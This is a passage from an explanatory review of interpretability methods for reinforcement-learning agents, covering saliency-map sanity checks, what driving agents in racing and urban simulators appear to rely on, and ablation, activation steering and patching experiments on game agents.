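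An average frame works best as a replacement when most of the scene stays still. From a moving car, the road bends left and right, so the average is likely to be a blur unlike anything the agent saw in training. CarRacing is a mixed case because the car and the indicator strip stay in place while the track moves. No replacement is neutral, so a saliency score always measures influence relative to the replacement chosen.

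### Finding a cue that the experimenters planted

A fair test of a saliency map is whether it highlights something already known to matter. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by adding "hint pixels", which encoded the move a strong agent would make, to the top of Atari frames. They trained networks to imitate the strong agent from these frames, and control networks from frames with random hint pixels. After 3 million frames, all the networks played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The blur maps differed clearly between the two kinds in all three games tested.

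The maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who watched a hint-reading agent and a control agent play Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, 15 thought the hint reader had the more robust strategy and 11 chose the control. When they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 8 chose the hint reader and 18 chose the control.

This is good evidence that blur maps can expose a crude shortcut. But the hint pixels were an easy test, because they sat in a fixed place apart from the game and only one explanation was possible once the map highlighted them. Maps of ordinary play can be explained in more than one way. One of the researchers' agents, trained by reinforcement learning, beat the built-in Pong opponent over 95% of the time, and its map highlighted its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had memorised a winning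 sequence against one predictable opponent. That may well be right, but they didn't report testing the agent against a different opponent. Similarly, when the map for an agent playing the racing game Enduro highlighted the distant mountains instead of a nearby car, they presumed that the agent was using the mountains to navigate.

A saliency map was more useful when it led researchers to check the agent's reward. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and its maps showed little saliency on the ghosts that hunt the player. They then found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it had little reason to track the ghosts.

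### Do the maps change when the weights are random?

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large convolutional network. They randomized its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down to the first layer, and compared the map at each stage with the original.

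Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM multiplied by it failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test image remained visible after several stages, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for an explanation of a working classifier.

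In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks had learned nothing general about what the images show. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each image.

Convolution itself partly explains why a saliency map can show edges even when the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, whose outputs are summed after negative values are set to zero. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring filter positions are active. In a uniform area, the same positions are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes and so does the gradient, which makes the edge visible in the map.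 Methods that multiply the gradient by the image, as integrated gradients does with a black reference, also carry the image's bright and dark shapes into the map.

This is a serious problem for driving, where the sharpest edges in the frame are often kerbs, lane markings and other cars. A saliency method that merely detects edges would highlight these, so the agent would appear to rely on the right parts of the picture whatever it had learned.

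Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared six gradient-based methods on reinforcement-learning agents in Breakout and Seaquest. They found, by contrast, that guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable maps, while plain gradients were too noisy for debugging. Guided backpropagation also helped them find two programming errors in a network that nevertheless scored well. The network has separate branches for the value of a situation and for the advantage of each action, and the maps for the value branch were strong but chaotic, which led them to both errors.

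Their debugging shows that the maps depended on the network to some extent. But they compared the methods by eye and didn't include the randomised-weight test that guided backpropagation had failed. A broken branch can garble a map even if the maps of working networks mostly trace outlines. So their results support using guided backpropagation to look for broken networks, but don't overturn Adebayo and colleagues' finding.

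They also looked for a link between the Grad-CAM maps and the action taken. They expected the maps to highlight the fish that the Seaquest submarine was fleeing or chasing, but found no sign of this. In one case, guided backpropagation through the value branch highlighted the oxygen gauge, although the agent had never learned to surface for air. The gauge can help predict that the game is about to end without helping the agent choose a move, so a map of the value estimate shouldn't be read as a map of the policy.

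### Do the brightest pixels matter most?

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) applied the same kind of randomisation test to saliency methods that hide parts of the frame. The test used DQN agents, which output one value estimate per action, and 1,000 frames from each of four Atari games.

Randomizing the output layer barely changed the saliency maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blur method. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps more sensitive to the output layer, but replacing the blur with black circles didn't. A likely reason is that any output layer, trained or random, tends to turn a large change in the layer below into a large change somewhere in its outputs, so adding up the changes over all actions mostly measures the layer below. For driving, this is another reason to map the steering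 alone.

Huber and colleagues then tested whether the pixels a map scores highest have the most effect on the agent's output. They start with a completely hidden frame and uncover 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with the highest-scored. If the map is right, the output should recover quickly, and the area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered should be large. They ran the test with the frame hidden by black and again with random noise. They also measured recovery separately for the agent's estimated value and for its preference for the chosen action over the others.

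The comparison covered five methods in all. Occlusion slides a small square of one colour over the frame. RISE covers the frame with many random masks and gives each pixel the average output over those masks, weighted by how visible the pixel is under each. LIME divides the frame into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the results. SARFA is designed to favour regions that specifically affect the chosen action. It hides a region and measures the drop in that action's probability, Δp, and the change in the other actions' relative probabilities, expressed as a divergence D. With K = 1/(1 + D), the score is 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is high only if the chosen action's probability drops substantially and the other actions' relative probabilities change little.

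The average results for the Ms. Pac-Man agent show how much depends on the hidden frame (higher is better):

| Map | Value, from black | Value, from noise | Action, from black | Action, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
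| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black squares is easily the best at recovering the value when the test starts from black, but it does worse than a random map when the test starts from noise. Changing the squares to grey reverses the result. So each version is good at predicting the effect of replacing pixels with something similar to its own squares. The results also vary a great deal between frames, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for the winning score of 3.08.

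The best method also depends on the output being recovered. SARFA was usually the best at recovering the action from a black image but rarely the best at recovering the value. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat all the methods in the main comparison at recovering the action from noise, although grey occlusion and blurred SARFA did better in follow-up runs.

These numbers don't give a single ranking, and the test itself may be misleading, because an agent's response to a mostly hidden frame may be a poor guide to how it normally plays. Huber and colleagues found that some agents assigned a higher value to a completely hidden frame than to the real one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning (2025)* still repeats a call for research into which kind of perturbation suits which task.

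### Do the explanations survive a change to the game?

Even a faithful saliency map needs interpretation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that cited saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One untested claim was that an agent in Enduro recognised dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains, and got ready for the next race.

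They then tested three such explanations on convolutional agents trained by reinforcement learning, using versions of Breakout and the maze game Amidar in which they could move objects and change the score directly. They made blur maps, gradient maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

Atrey and colleagues found that whether a saliency map lit up at a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout depended heavily on location. The map had lit up at a gap that the agent had made in the wall. The popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at such tunnels, because a ball that gets behind the wall scores many points. If so, the map should also light up at a tunnel elsewhere. When they shifted the bricks sideways and mirrored them, with and without the ball and paddle, the bright spot didn't reliably follow the tunnel.

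In saliency maps for agents playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agents' rewards changed in every case, often because the agents died early, but the brightness of the score barely changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was at most 0.29 for any kind of map.

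Finally, Atrey and colleagues tested the impression that enemies in Amidar get brighter in saliency maps as they approach the player. In blur maps from ordinary play, an enemy's brightness was weakly correlated with its distance from the player, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction.

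These results count against the explanations more than against the maps. The Breakout agent may have learned to use a tunnel on only one side of the screen, in which case a map that ignores other tunnels is faithful. In Amidar, the map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score altered how well the agent played. But the map couldn't show what the agent used the score for, or which changes to it would harm play most. Huber and colleagues make the related criticism that when a hypothesis fails in this kind of study, it isn't clear whether the map was wrong or a person misread it.

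### Comparing maps across agents and over training

A more recent approach avoids interpreting single frames. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency within each labelled object, such as the ball or the bricks, and follow the totals through training. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. Leaving out a weighting over hidden units, the score of an object o is

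h(o) = average over frames of Σ R_p, for all pixels p in o

where R_p is the relevance of pixel p. They use the same 50 frames throughout. If the map merely traced edges, it would trace the same edges at every stage of training, so a change in the totals must come from a change in the weights.

They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four reinforcement learning algorithms. Before the agents' scores had improved much, all their maps shifted from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% with PPO and A2C, which both train a policy and a value function together.

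This difference suggests that recolouring the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents most. Beylier and colleagues tested it by measuring

Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal

where r is the average reward over ten episodes. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training, which means that almost all the reward was gone. For PPO and A2C, it stayed around 0. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. QR-DQN normally scored about as well as PPO and A2C, at around 400 points, so the reward alone gave no warning of its weakness. The difference in brick saliency also appeared with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method.

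This is the best evidence so far that saliency can help predict which agents will fail when colours change. But it compares four algorithms that differ in many ways, and it doesn't show that an individual agent with a brighter map over the bricks will be more fragile. Someone also has to label the objects in advance, so the method can miss a cue that nobody thought to label.

Beylier and colleagues also trained agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The maps still gave this ball some weight, and a separate experiment confirmed that it affected the agents' behavior. When the researchers offered the agents one ball or the other over 100 trials, the agents sometimes went for the useless one.

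### Turning a map into a test

A saliency map can help researchers decide where to look next, but it doesn't show why the agent acted. The kerb's score of 0.03125 means that blurring the kerb changed the steering. The agent might use the kerb's position, its red and white paint, or its contrast with the road, and the blur disturbs all three. A sensible map also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well on other measures. Dai and colleagues found that their maps didn't always agree with quantitative measures of the same agents, even after they had improved the maps.

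Atrey and colleagues recommend stating the explanation so that an experiment could refute it. It should name what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour follows. For the car, this could be "the left kerb is bright, the agent has learned to judge its distance from the kerb, and it steers away when the kerb gets closer".

A simulator can test each part of this. Moving the kerb half a metre towards the car, with its paint unchanged, should make the agent steer further right. Repainting the kerb without moving it should not affect the steering. If the steering changes with the paint but not with the kerb's position, the agent depends on the kerb, as the map suggested, but not on its distance.

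## What do the networks of driving agents turn out to use?

Researchers who inspected driving agents in racing games, in simulated towns and on real roads have reported four kinds of cues: scenery around the track, road lines and edges, contrasts of colour or brightness, and other road users. Some researchers tested road lines and other road users by removing them and measuring the effect. The findings about scenery and colour rest mainly on heat maps and casual observation, with only indirect tests.

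### Scenery on a familiar track

Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to drive time trials, alone on the track, in the realistic racing game Gran Turismo 7. The encoder has four convolutional layers and receives a 64-by-64-pixel view from the front of the car. Later layers also receive 17 numbers describing the car's motion and recent steering. The agent adjusts the steering by up to 3 degrees and sets the throttle or brake ten times a second. The researchers trained separate agents for three tracks and recorded 500 laps on each. The agents beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human players in 94.0% of laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and every lap at Spa.

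To find out what influenced the steering, Vasco and colleagues used guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation. They show maps for two sections of each track. On a Monza straight, the maps highlighted the horizon, the tree line and distant patches of shade. In a chicane, a quick pair of opposite bends, the highlights moved from the inside kerb of the coming bend to the opposite kerb. They also covered the rear-view mirror, which the game draws at the top of the picture.

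Six short sections are a small sample, and one of them is only 94 metres long. The method is also poorly suited to picking out a tree line. The last convolutional layer has 4 × 4 positions, so each cell of the Grad-CAM map covers a sixteenth of the frame. All the finer detail comes from guided backpropagation, and the combination of the two failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomised weights.

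Vasco and colleagues tested the highlighted pixels as a group, using the five best agents from each Monza training run. When they blacked out random pixels at every step, the agents reliably completed laps with 10% of the image missing but never with 20%. Blacking out the highlighted pixels, which on average made up no more than 5% of the image, hurt their driving significantly. So the highlighted pixels matter more than a similar number of scattered ones. But the test doesn't show whether the tree line matters on its own, because the kerbs and the horizon were blacked out with it. Highlighted pixels also tend to lie together, and a solid black patch may disturb a network more than scattered black dots. A stricter comparison would black out patches of the same size and shape elsewhere in the frame.

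In a separate test, Vasco and colleagues trained new agents with the mirror blacked out of the image. These agents still consistently beat the fastest human, so the mirror isn't necessary. This doesn't show that the original agents ignored it, since a new network can learn to rely on something else. Testing that would require covering the mirror while the original agents drive. The researchers concluded that the highlights on the mirror are a by-product of training on a track whose layout never changes.

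That kind of training also explains why scenery would be useful. At 250 km/h, the car covers about 7 metres between decisions, and a bend far ahead may take up only a few pixels or be out of sight. The outline of the trees is much larger and differs from place to place, so the agent can use it to work out where it is and when to brake. The training method also encourages this, because during training the value function receives the exact shape of the next six seconds of road instead of the camera image. Its estimate of an action's value can therefore take into account bends that the camera doesn't show yet. The policy doesn't receive this information, so it can prepare for those bends only by recognising the place.

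The same habit could cause a crash on a changed track. If a bend were moved 30 metres closer but the trees stayed where they were, an agent that times its braking by the trees would brake 30 metres too late, while one that judges the distance from the kerbs would adapt. Vasco and colleagues didn't test this. Their closest experiment changed the time of day, which alters the clouds and the lighting, and the agents could no longer complete a lap. This fits reliance on distant scenery, but different lighting also changes how the road looks, so the failure doesn't show which part of the picture was responsible.

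Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, extended the work to races against 19 cars driven by the game. Their convolutional encoder has the same filter sizes, strides and channel numbers as the Nature CNN, and a recurrent layer after it carries information from one frame to the next. To limit overfitting to static features, they shifted the training images randomly by up to 4 pixels, and after 2,000 of the 20,000 rounds of training they restarted the network from fresh weights, using the more varied driving recorded by then. Even so, heat maps for straight sections highlighted tree lines, skylines and the point where the road vanishes.

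These maps cover one short sequence at Spa, with frames half a second apart. Lee and colleagues made them with integrated gradients, using a blurred copy of each frame as the reference. Blurring barely changes plain areas, so these score close to zero, while sharp edges can score highly. The method therefore favours a dark tree line against a bright sky over smooth tarmac, whatever the network has learned. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the network relies on the highlighted pixels by removing them. They cite the earlier blackout result instead, but it came from a different network and a different kind of map.

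Both teams point out that the maps highlight areas similar to those where racing drivers look. This makes the maps plausible but isn't evidence that they are faithful.

### Lane lines and road edges

Evidence about the road itself is stronger because researchers have deleted individual lines from it. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues studied a lane-following agent in Duckietown, a driving simulator whose roads have a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. They trained the agent with PPO to set its speed and steering from a single 120-by-160-pixel colour image, and rewarded it for driving fast and keeping to the right side of the lane.

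Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest part of each image that the agent needs. Their method trains a second, convolutional network to produce a mask, which gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens whatever has a low weight, and the agent then acts on the darkened image. Earlier methods chose a mask that kept the action the same. Yang and colleagues objected that two different actions can serve the same purpose. For example, moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid the same oncoming car and earn the same reward. They therefore chose the mask that keeps the reward the same, by maximising the average over frames of

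−[R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(m·s))]² − α·Σm

Here s is the frame, π the agent's fixed policy, m the mask, and R(s, a) the reward for taking action a in that situation. Σm is the sum of the mask's weights, and α sets how strongly the method favours a small mask. Without this last term, a mask that hid nothing would be perfect. The simulator doesn't provide gradients for its reward, so the researchers trained the mask network by reinforcement learning as well.

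Masks that preserved the action highlighted all three lines, while those that preserved the reward highlighted only the right white line, or the left one when it was the only line in view. Yang and colleagues also removed the lines from the road one at a time and averaged the agent's return over 100 random seeds. Removing the yellow line made little difference, removing the left white line lowered the return slightly, and removing the right white line lowered it sharply. They point out that the road always has the same width, so the right line is enough to locate the other two.

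Yang and colleagues conclude that the highlights on the yellow line were redundant. They were redundant for earning reward, but the line probably does affect the steering. In another experiment, the agent's actions on masked images differed more from its normal actions when the yellow line was missing, and less when the researchers added two extra yellow lines. So whether the agent "uses" the line depends on whether that means steering by it or needing it to drive well. The researchers also retrained the agent on roads without a yellow line and found that the action-preserving mask still highlighted the line. They took this as proof that the highlights were irrelevant, but a network trained without yellow lines can still react to one.

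Matching the reward of a single step can miss cues for a distant bend, which may not affect the reward until later. When the researchers matched the reward over ten steps, the mask again highlighted the white lines, but further ahead.

Road lines had already appeared in heat maps of networks trained by imitation. The best-known example is PilotNet, a convolutional network that NVIDIA trained to steer a real car by copying the steering angles of human drivers. It is small by current standards, with 250,000 parameters according to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Bojarski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, used the network's feature maps to highlight the parts of each image that most affect the steering. NVIDIA reports that the highlights fell on lane markings, road edges, other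 vehicles and roadside bushes, although nobody had labelled any of these for the network.

Bojarski and colleagues tested their maps by shifting the highlighted regions of the images and comparing the effect on steering with that of shifting the background or the whole image. Gu (2017) reports in *How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* that shifting the highlighted regions had a similar effect to shifting the whole image, while shifting the background did not. This supports the map as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the lane markings from that of the bushes, because both moved together.

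*Feature Analysis and Selection for Training an End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Controller* (2017) describes a more selective test on convolutional networks that learned by imitation in the TORCS racing simulator. The researchers divided the test images into sky, roadside and road, and removed one region at a time. None of the networks performed well without the road. The sky mattered least, and the researchers suggest leaving it out of training to save time. They recommend keeping the roadside because they found it useful for coping with varied scenarios. They say they don't know which part of the road matters most, but the Duckietown experiment later showed this for one agent.

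The low importance of the sky need not conflict with the skylines highlighted in Gran Turismo, because an agent can recognise a place by the outline of its trees, which belong to the roadside, without needing the sky above them. The tasks also differ, since a network that copies ordinary steering can do well by following the visible road, whereas one that competes for lap times gains from knowing what comes next. Establishing whether the Gran Turismo agents do use the tree line would still take the same kind of removal test.

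### Colour and brightness

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Brain-inspired System*, trained an agent on tracks from the video game Mario Kart 64 and noticed that it was more sensitive to green grass than to yellow sand. The agent has four convolutional layers followed by a recurrent one, and was trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each of five actions. The researchers timed ten races on each of three tracks, but didn't measure the agent's sensitivity to grass or sand. They also trained a separate network for each track because the terrain differed, so the observations about grass and sand may come from different networks.

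Despite how it sounds, this isn't a finding about colour. The software converted every frame to greyscale before the agent received it, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this conversion caused the difference. A common formula for the brightness of a pixel is

0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Suppose the road is light grey, with red, green and blue values all at 180, which gives it a brightness of 180. Sand with the values 200, 180 and 130 also has a brightness of 180, so the edge between road and sand disappears. Grass with the values 60, 160 and 60 has a brightness of 119 and remains easy to distinguish. With a darker road, the edge with the grass could disappear instead. Chen and colleagues planned to retrain with full colour to test their explanation.

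In a more careful test of whether colour helps, Vasco and colleagues trained new Gran Turismo agents on greyscale images of Monza, and these were slower than agents trained on colour images. Colour therefore carries information useful for racing, but the result doesn't show how the agents use it. They could be using it to separate kerb from tarmac or to recognise a place by its trees.

The mask in the Duckietown study also highlighted grass beside the road when the agent failed at a zigzag turn unlike any in its training. Yang and colleagues inferred that the agent had mistaken the grass for something important. They may be right, but the turn was also new to the network that produces the masks, so the mistake may have been in the mask.

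### Other road users

When another car was close, Lee and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the lower part of its body and the shadow beneath it. The researchers suggest that the agent uses these to judge whether it can overtake. They also traced the agent's action in the last frame of the sequence back through the recurrent layer, and found that the action depended partly on the other car's appearance in earlier frames. In a retraining experiment in Tokyo, agents without the recurrent layer couldn't overtake anyone, which showed that memory matters. But only the heat maps support the finding about shadows and lower bodywork. A simple test would be to erase the shadow and leave the car in place.

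Deleting the other road user is a more direct test of whether the agent responds to it. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent named Alberti, which they trained in their own simulator, also called Pictura. Alberti learned by self-play, in which copies of the same policy controlled all the moving road users and each copy learned from the encounters. Its input is four camera views of 96 by 54 pixels, drawn as coloured shapes without textures or lighting. A small convolutional network processes each view, and an attention layer condenses the resulting feature maps. The researchers trained Alberti with PPO for 50 billion steps, equivalent to about 35 million kilometres of driving.

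For comparison, they trained a second agent that receives the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, including those it couldn't see from the car. They then took recorded scenes, deleted one nearby road user at a time, and calculated

ΔV = V(o) − V(o′)

ΔP = P(brake | o) − P(brake | o′)

where o is the original observation, o′ is the observation without that road user, V is the value estimate, and P(brake) is the total probability of all actions that slow the car. Over 88,000 deletions in 16 scenes, Alberti's responses shrank as more of the road user was hidden and reached zero when it was completely out of sight. The second agent kept responding even then.

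The effect had to be zero, because deleting someone who is completely hidden leaves Alberti's camera images unchanged and the network has no memory of earlier frames. Deleting a visible road user is more informative, since it changes both the value estimate and the probability of braking. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues moved one pedestrian along a path that passed behind a vehicle. Alberti's braking response rose as the pedestrian came into view, was strongest when the pedestrian was fully visible, and faded as the pedestrian went behind the vehicle.

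The two agents also took over the same car as it approached a blind corner, in hundreds of paired runs. When another car was hidden behind the corner, Alberti approached more slowly than the second agent. It was just as cautious at similar corners with nobody behind them, where the second agent accelerated. So something visible must make Alberti slow down, most likely the wall that blocks its view or the layout of the junction. Removing the wall while leaving the junction unchanged would show which.

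Alberti uses traffic lights poorly. In medium traffic, its red-light violation rate was 0.058, compared with 0.009 for a version of the second agent that didn't receive certain measurements a camera can't supply. Yin and colleagues suggest that the lights may be too small in the camera images, where they cover only a few pixels, whereas the other agent receives their state directly.

Alberti probably depends less on landmarks than the Gran Turismo agents appear to. Its simplified images don't include trees or a skyline, and it trained on several maps instead of one track. Without further training, it also reached 86% of its goals on road layouts taken from recordings of real traffic, compared with 72% for the agent with full information. An agent that had memorised particular places could hardly have done this. But the simulator draws the new layouts in the same style as the old ones, so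 the result doesn't show how Alberti would handle a change in appearance.

An agent's network can also contain information about other cars that its driving doesn't depend on. In *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020) trained an agent in the CARLA driving simulator, using images from a camera and from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The agent compresses these inputs into a short list of numbers, and another part of the network uses the list to draw an overhead map of the surroundings. They supplied correct maps during training, so the network learned to keep the information needed for the map in the list. As with a linear probe, a correctly drawn car shows that the list contains that car's position, but not that the agent uses the position to decide when to brake.

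## Does changing a feature inside the network change the driving?

A channel that responds to left bends may affect only the value estimate and not the steering. Its top-activating frames look the same whether or not it affects steering, and a linear probe can decode the bend from it in both cases.

This is why an intervention is stronger evidence than a picture of a feature. A picture shows what usually accompanies a high activation, while an intervention shows what happens when the activation changes and the rest of the layer stays the same. An intervention can also be more specific than editing the image. Removing the right white line in Duckietown altered every channel that responds to the line, so it showed that the agent needed the line but not which of those channels the steering depends on.

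### Ablation, steering and activation patching

Let h be the activations of one layer for one frame, and h_k the part that belongs to channel k.

Ablation removes a feature, most simply by setting h_k to zero at every position. But zero may be a value that the later layers never receive in ordinary driving, for example if a channel stays at 3 on a straight road and rises to 5 at a bend. The car might then swerve because the value is unusual rather than because information about the bend is missing. Replacing h_k with its average over many frames reduces this risk.

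Steering, in this sense, has nothing to do with the wheel. It means adding a feature to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction across the channels and α sets the strength of the change. If the car turns further left as α increases, the later layers can use this direction to control the car. They may not use it in normal driving, because a large α can produce activations that no real road would produce.

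Activation patching copies values from one run of the network into another. If x is a frame of a straight road and x′ is a frame of a left bend, the patch replaces channel k's values h_k(x) with h_k(x′) and leaves the other channels alone. If the agent now steers left on the straight road, this channel is enough to cause the turn. Copying from the straight road into the bend tests whether the channel is necessary for the turn. The copied values are realistic on their own, but they may never have occurred together with the other channels' values.

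Researchers can measure the effect of changing a feature in two ways. In an open-loop test, they run the network on recorded frames and compare its outputs with and without the change. In a closed-loop test, the agent drives with and without the change, and each action affects the next frame. Only the closed-loop test shows whether the car stays on the road. But once the actions in the two runs differ, the frames differ too, so it is harder to trace a later difference to its cause.

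### Removing a hazard detector from the CoinRun agent

One of the clearest ablations of a convolutional agent trained by reinforcement learning dates from 2020. The researchers who found readable object detectors in the third layer of the CoinRun agent tried to make the agent blind to one kind of object at a time. They took the direction v that their factorisation had associated with buzzsaws and removed it from the input to the next layer, using the matrix

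P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

The identity matrix I leaves a list of activations unchanged, and the second term picks out the part along v. For example, if a layer has three channels and v = (1, 1, 0), P turns the activations (5, 3, 2) into (1, −1, 2). The first two channels still differ by 2, but their sum, which is what v measures, is now zero.

The researchers made this step permanent by editing the network's weights. At each of the 25 positions in the next layer's 5 × 5 filters, the weights form a matrix W with one row for each of the 32 incoming channels and one column per outgoing channel. They replaced every W with PW. Because v consisted almost entirely of one channel, this was nearly the same as deleting the weights applied to that channel.

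They made a second edit in the same way for enemies moving left, and tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
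| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common but left other failures almost unchanged, so it did not make the agent worse in general. The second edit was slightly less specific, since collisions with enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, so some of the ones hit may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted to them.

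The last row shows that when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature therefore had only about 39% of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws: (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37). The edited network must still detect buzzsaws in some other way, possibly through the channel group that the researchers had labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". They briefly tried repeating the edit, but couldn't get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities.

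An ablation that has a small effect is hard to interpret. If ablating a lane-line channel barely changes the steering, the agent may not depend on the line, or another channel may carry the same information. Saliency maps have the same problem when the agent can use either of two kerbs. Comparing the ablation with the removal of the object itself, as in CoinRun, helps to tell these cases apart. If removing the line from the image sends the car off the road but ablating the channel doesn't, the network has other line detectors that the ablation missed.

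### Changing where a maze agent thinks the cheese is

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) used activation patching on a convolutional agent trained by reinforcement learning to reach cheese in a maze. The cheese always appeared towards the top right during training, so the agent partly learned the shortcut of heading for that corner. When Trim and Grayston later removed the cheese from a maze, their agent still chose to move up with a probability of more than 80%.

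The 2023 study identified channels whose activations track the position of the cheese. The researchers then replaced these activations with ones recorded in another maze, where the cheese was somewhere else. If the later layers get the cheese's position from these channels, the mouse should head for where the cheese was in that maze, even though its input image hasn't changed.

Changing these channels redirected the agent but didn't fully control it. When the copied activations came from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right. This may be because its preference for the top right corner doesn't depend on the cheese channels, so changing them doesn't remove it. If so, ablating only the cheese channels would leave an agent that still moves with apparent purpose, but towards the wrong place.

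The choice of layer also matters. Trim and Grayston looked for channels that respond to the cheese early in their maze network. In the second block of layers, several feature maps were active near the mouse, but none was active specifically at the cheese. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may combine the necessary information only in deeper layers. If so, ablating early channels one by one could give the false impression that the agent ignores the cheese.

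### When one channel stands for several objects

The cheese agent had only one goal. In 2026, researchers following up this work used PPO to train an agent to play Heist, a maze game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and then takes a gem. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, like the CoinRun agent's. The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, although the researchers had expected to find channels for particular objects.

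They showed this by recording the activations as the agent followed the same route through a T-shaped maze, with each of the four objects in turn at the end. A channel's average value rose and fell in much the same way whichever object was there. In the last convolutional layer, the average correlation between these curves was 0.93. But the overall level of the curve changed with the object, so the channel's strength carried information about which object it was.

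A very simple form of steering could change the agent's target. The researchers put the four objects in separate arms of a maze without locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Without steering, it chose the blue key in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every value in the last convolutional layer made it choose the green key in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%.

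The researchers' explanation is that negative values mark the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to do. When it collects an object, the values around that location rise towards zero. Adding a constant to the whole layer therefore makes the activations look like those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. They aren't sure why subtracting a constant favours the red key.

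The researchers tested the explanation by setting the channels' values to zero in three arms of the maze. The agent then always went to the fourth arm, though every path was still open. Zero is a normal value for these channels, so this is better evidence than the uniform shift, which may push the network into states it never reaches in play. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, so this part of the mechanism marks places to visit regardless of which object is there.

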